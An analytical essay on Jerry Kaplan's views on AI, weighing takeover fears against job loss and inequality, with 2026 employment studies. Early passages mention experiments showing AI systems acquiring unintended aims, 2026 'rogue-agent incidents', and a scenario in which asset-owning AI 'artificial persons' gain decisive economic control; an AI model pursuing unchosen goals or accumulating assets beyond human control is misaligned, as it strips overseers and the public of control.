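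So Kaplan was right that developers can teach a machine restraint, but doing so has turned out to be harder than he expected when he asked about HAL, "How hard is it?" These experiments show that a system can pick up an aim its makers didn't choose, which Kaplan called inexplicable, though none of them shows a system attempting a takeover.

### The October 2026 interview

Kaplan returned to the subject after a month of unusual public alarm. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. AI agents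 had also acted in ways their operators had not intended that year, in what the magazine *Quillette* called "the rogue-agent incidents".

*Quillette* published Kaplan's interview on 8 October. Lehmann, the interviewer, began by calling the recent coverage "hysteria", and Kaplan agreed that the debate had gone badly wrong. He said that people from different communities, with different interests, were stirring up fear among the public. He dismissed the scenario in which machines come alive and rebel, which he had described to *Publishers Weekly* in 2024, as "complete and absolute nonsense". He wanted the public to concentrate on risks that are "near term, obvious".

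Kaplan's scenario had hardly changed in two years, although AI systems had. The scenario also leaves out the version that worries Bostrom and Russell, in which no machine comes alive. Even if Kaplan's answer is right, the coffee robot could still be a problem.

In Lehmann's introductory summary, chatbots can't bite, but agents are "another matter". The same model can power both, so an agent needn't want anything that a chatbot doesn't, but it can act. If agents are more dangerous, that is mostly because of what people allow them to do, not what the agents want. The risks Lehmann lists are still far short of a takeover.

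### Machines that own things

Kaplan's own 2015 book describes people losing control to machines that want nothing. *The hidden dangers of our robotic rivals* (Kaplan, 2015), an excerpt adapted from the book, describes the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010. By then, computer programs started about 60% of securities trades. That afternoon the Dow Jones index fell more than 1,000 points in minutes, and over $1 trillion in value disappeared. Kaplan writes that the programs were "doing exactly what they were designed to do", which was to make fractions of a cent from the mistakes of slower human traders. With too few humans left to exploit, the programs began exploiting each other.

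The Chicago Mercantile Exchange ended the crash by halting trading for five seconds. This off switch worked partly because the trading programs had no way to reach it. Kaplan still concluded, "The sorry truth is that our fate is in the hands of the machines", and he extended this to network security and war. John Gilbey, who reviewed the book for Times Higher Education, concluded from it that AI systems "don't need red laser eyes to be dangerous".

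Kaplan goes further in the book and envisages "artificial persons" that exist in law and hold assets, according to getAbstract's summary. Corporations are already legal persons in this sense and can own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. Kaplan told his New York audience in December 2016 that the law would probably eventually grant some robots a similar status "as a matter of expediency".

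Kaplan sees legal personhood partly as a means of control. Bay Area Science, announcing a talk of his on the subject, said that giving capable systems rights and responsibilities would help make them respect society's norms. For example, a program would have to pass the bar exam before it gave legal advice. Kaplan told the New York audience that a robot lawyer that misbehaved could be disbarred.

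Ownership is harder to control. A program with its own assets could invest them, keep the proceeds and pay for its upkeep. No shareholder would need to benefit, and property law would protect the program's assets. In a passage that the bookseller Porchlight Books quotes from the book, Kaplan warns of "a struggle of assets against people". He writes that without precautions about "who—or what—may own assets", the richest 1 percent could "shrink to the 0 percent", and the economy could go "motoring on without us".

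If such owners came to hold decisive control, that would be an AI takeover, though Kaplan doesn't call it one. It wouldn't require superintelligence, rebellion or resentful machines. Unlike Bostrom's story, it depends on laws that people can refuse to pass, which favours Kaplan. But that safeguard is weaker than it looks, because a corporation can already own almost anything, and Wineberg reports that the book considers companies run by robots, whose owners might be offshore corporations with no human in charge.

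## Why did he think jobs and wealth were the real issues?

Kaplan's main concern in *Humans Need Not Apply* is jobs and wealth, rather than machines that own companies. He expects people to lose work faster than they can learn new skills, while the owners of the machines collect most of the gains.

Kaplan saw AI as "a natural extension of the history of automation", as he told a Carnegie Council audience in January 2016. When a machine takes over a task, the skill behind it loses its value, as happened to weavers. New kinds of work appear, but they require different skills, so people can be out of work while employers struggle to find staff. Kaplan thought the United States had neither the retraining nor the safety net to deal with this. Automation also creates wealth, which goes mainly to the people who can afford to buy the machines. In the Industrial Revolution, those were the mill owners.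 Kaplan, who already considered American income inequality "a national disgrace", expected that this time they would be companies like Google and Facebook.

Kaplan is alarmed mostly by the speed of automation. According to Porchlight Books, the book compares automation to global warming, in which species die out when the climate changes too fast for them to adapt. Kaplan asks readers to imagine that Americans had left farming over two decades instead of two centuries. He told the Carnegie Council audience that there would have been plenty of food, but nobody would have had the money to buy it. He expected AI to cause a comparable shift within "the next couple of decades".

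### Checking his figures

Kaplan said in his talks that 90% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1800 and that about 2% do now. The book gives 80% and 1.5%. He was right that the share fell, but wrong that it was still 90% only 150 years ago. By 1900 it was about 40%. The number of farm workers kept rising until about 1910, so for a century the share fell mainly because other kinds of work grew faster, which was a much gentler process than the one he fears.

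He also told a Carnegie Council audience in December 2016 that average household income had risen from $1,000 in 1800 to about $50,000, after inflation, and doubled every 40 years. Those figures are consistent, since a fiftyfold rise over 216 years means a doubling about every 38 years. But he sometimes said that the whole economy doubles every 40 years, which understates its growth. Total American output nearly tripled in the 40 years to 2016, partly because the population grew. Median household income rose by only about a fifth over the same period. This supports his larger point, since the gains were clearly not shared evenly.

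### How his remedies would work

For people whose skills have lost their value, Kaplan proposes a job mortgage, a training loan that the borrower repays only from a share of future income. He credits the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, among others. The lender takes the risk that the training doesn't lead to a job, whereas an American with an ordinary student loan owes the full sum regardless.

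Suppose a warehouse worker borrows $20,000 for a nursing course. She agrees to pay the lender 10% of her income for ten years, but stops early if her payments reach $25,000. These invented figures show how she would fare, compared with an ordinary loan on which she owes $25,000 in total:

| After the course | Yearly payment | Total paid, job mortgage | Total owed, ordinary loan |
|---|---|---|---|
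| Nursing job at $50,000 | $5,000 | $25,000, after 5 years | $25,000 |
| Part-time work at $20,000 | $2,000 | $20,000, after 10 years | $25,000 |
| No work | $0 | $0 | $25,000 |

The lender now has a reason to care what she studies. If 80% of the students on the course get the nursing job and the rest find no work, the lender receives 0.8 × $25,000 = $20,000 on average and breaks even. If only half get the job, the average is $12,500, and no sensible lender would finance the course. Kaplan wants this effect. He thinks government loans let people train for work nobody needs, and that private lenders would back nurses before lawyers. In the book's version, according to the *Star Tribune*, a company also agrees to hire the person in return for a tax break.

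The scheme depends on lenders and employers predicting which skills will pay for years to come, which is hardest when technology is changing fast. Lenders would also tend to avoid 60-year-olds, who might retire before repaying much, even though older workers are among those most likely to need retraining.

Kaplan also supports either a guaranteed basic income, which is a regular payment to everyone, or a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes. Under a negative income tax, for example, the tax office might pay anyone who earns less than $30,000 half the difference. Someone who earns nothing would receive $15,000. Someone who earns $10,000 would receive another $10,000, for a total of $20,000, and so would still be better off working. He compared the idea to the Homestead Acts, under which the government gave land, then the main form of wealth, to people willing to farm it. He said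 "study after study" had shown that a basic income encourages people to take risks and start businesses, but he didn't name any of the studies.

He thought the country could pay for this out of growth, without taking anything from today's rich, because it would have twice as much money in 40 years. But at that rate, income would be only 19% higher after ten years and 41% higher after twenty, and he expected much of the disruption to have happened by then.

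The book's proposal on ownership more directly addresses who gets the gains. Companies would pay less tax if many people owned their shares, and a government-certified score, the "public benefit index", would measure how widely ownership was spread. Americans could also choose the firms in which to invest some of their Social Security, the national pension. If income that used to go to workers goes to the owners of machines, it makes sense for workers to be owners too, but they would need large shareholdings. A worker with $10,000 in shares that pay 4% a year gets $400 a year, which replaces very little of a wage.

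### "Plenty of jobs"

Kaplan is less consistent about how bad things will get. In the book, he says Karl Marx was right that workers lose the struggle with the owners of capital, and he counts managers and doctors among the workers. He writes that the wealthy "will need few, if any, people to work for them at ...". Five months after the book came out, he told the January audience that there would be "plenty of jobs".

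Sondra Stein, an audience member, suggested that there would be fewer jobs than people. Kaplan pointed to earlier waves of automation and said that a richer society would pay people to do more things, such as growing prize orchids or playing in symphony orchestras. Two of his daughters had just found jobs, one at a company selling online courses and the other promoting restaurants on social media. He said neither job had existed when they entered high school. Stein said she wasn't sure people could always extrapolate from the past.

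The two positions partly fit together if the hardship is temporary, but the line about the wealthy describes a lasting condition.

Stein's doubt has also become harder to answer. Farm workers could move into factories and offices because farm machines couldn't do the work there. In December 2016 Kaplan was still telling audiences that engineers were not building "ever more general technologies" that would take people's jobs, but by 2024 he thought generative AI was much more general. If the same system can do both the old jobs and the new ones, the history of farming is a poor guide to what will happen to displaced workers.

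Kaplan advised readers of Publishers Weekly to see generative AI as a tool that would enhance their careers. But in his 2024 book, *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote, "Software engineering, as it's practiced today, is dead", a line which Kirkus Reviews quoted in its review. He predicted that everyone would be a programmer and that the cost of programs would fall almost to zero.

### What has happened to jobs

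The United States had more software engineers per capita in 2025 than in 2021 (Lemire, 2026, *The data does not show mass unemployment*). One explanation, from Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, is that AI speeds up writing the code, but people still have to decide what to build and see that it gets delivered. Kaplan's phrase "as it's practiced today" allows for this, since the work can change completely while engineers keep their jobs.

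American listings for software jobs rose 15% while employment among young developers fell 20%, according to Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026). Senior and AI-related roles led the recovery.

The same split appears in the wider economy. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month, and ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how readily it could perform their tasks. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. The more exposed group is therefore 19% smaller than it would be if it had kept pace with the less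 exposed group. A year earlier the gap was 15%.

Experienced workers show no such gap. Companies have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and the declines are concentrated where people use AI to do tasks in place of a worker. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all of this. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, the effect shrinks when they account for education, and it is weaker in national surveys.

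If AI is the main cause, Kaplan was right about the general problem but expected it to hurt different people. He pictured the weaver, whose long experience suddenly becomes worthless, but so far experience seems to protect workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can more easily replace knowledge learned from books and courses than knowledge picked up on the job. This is a problem for the job mortgage, because a training loan mostly pays for the first kind. The employer's promise to hire may therefore be worth more than the loan.

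Other data make the picture less alarming. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no spike in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, and no significant increase even when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching for one. This doesn't necessarily contradict the payroll records, since a graduate who can't get a programming job may take a different one. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) studied graduates by major in *Graduating into Disruption*. According to the Census Bureau's summary, those from the most exposed majors had employment rates 5 percentage points lower soon after graduating and earned 13% less, partly because they moved into worse-paid sectors.

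In France, hiring of young people into permanent jobs has also fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, according to Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues in *Generative AI* (October 2026). Yet firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people overall as other firms.

There are some signs of the new jobs Kaplan promised. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) cites a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers from the summer of 2026. About 3% (roughly 38 people) said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6% (roughly 75) said they had landed one that didn't exist before AI. But workers can't report losing jobs that employers never advertised, and the payroll records suggest that these missing jobs account for most of the damage.

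There is less evidence about who gets the gains. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations and found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower where people used AI heavily. The lowest-paid quarter of workers lost most, and top earners showed no significant effect. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, infer that companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay. This is almost exactly what Kaplan predicted, but they measured wages, not profits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the adjustment came through employment rather than base pay. Kaplan's claim about wealth is plausible, but these studies don't settle it.

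### Does talk of takeover crowd out these problems?

Kaplan said in January 2016 that people were neglecting unemployment and inequality because they were thinking "the Terminator is coming". His own audience didn't fit that description. Of the nine people who asked questions that day, two asked about machines becoming intelligent or dangerous, and most of the others asked about income, jobs, discrimination or privacy.

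The three experiments by Hoes and Gilardi provide far better evidence, because readers of dramatic warnings stayed worried about present harms. All three took place in 2024. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short opening texts describing AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much each would matter.

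The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Participants still considered immediate harms more likely than a catastrophe. Kaplan's best support is a result from the second experiment, where readers of the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The larger third experiment found no such drop.

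The experiments don't settle questions about funding and regulation, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. If takeover talk rose while jobs were neglected in those areas, that still wouldn't prove that one caused the other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about the claim that such talk feeds hype and investment. ChatGPT may have increased both the investment and the fear.

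Kaplan's case is stronger if the aim is to get the public to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and say that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. That is a reason to talk more about work, but it doesn't show that the danger of extinction is unreal.

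The philosopher Huw Price asks in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, and about the connections between them. Kaplan's own warning about machines that own assets connects the two, because it concerns both wealth and control. Money and working hours are limited, but the two problems mostly need different people. Kaplan himself said in January 2016 that engineers shouldn't have to solve the social problems their work creates. He saw those as political questions that plenty of people at places like the Carnegie Council already worried about. "Let them worry about them", he said. By the same reasoning, engineers can work on keeping machines under control while economists and legislators work on jobs.
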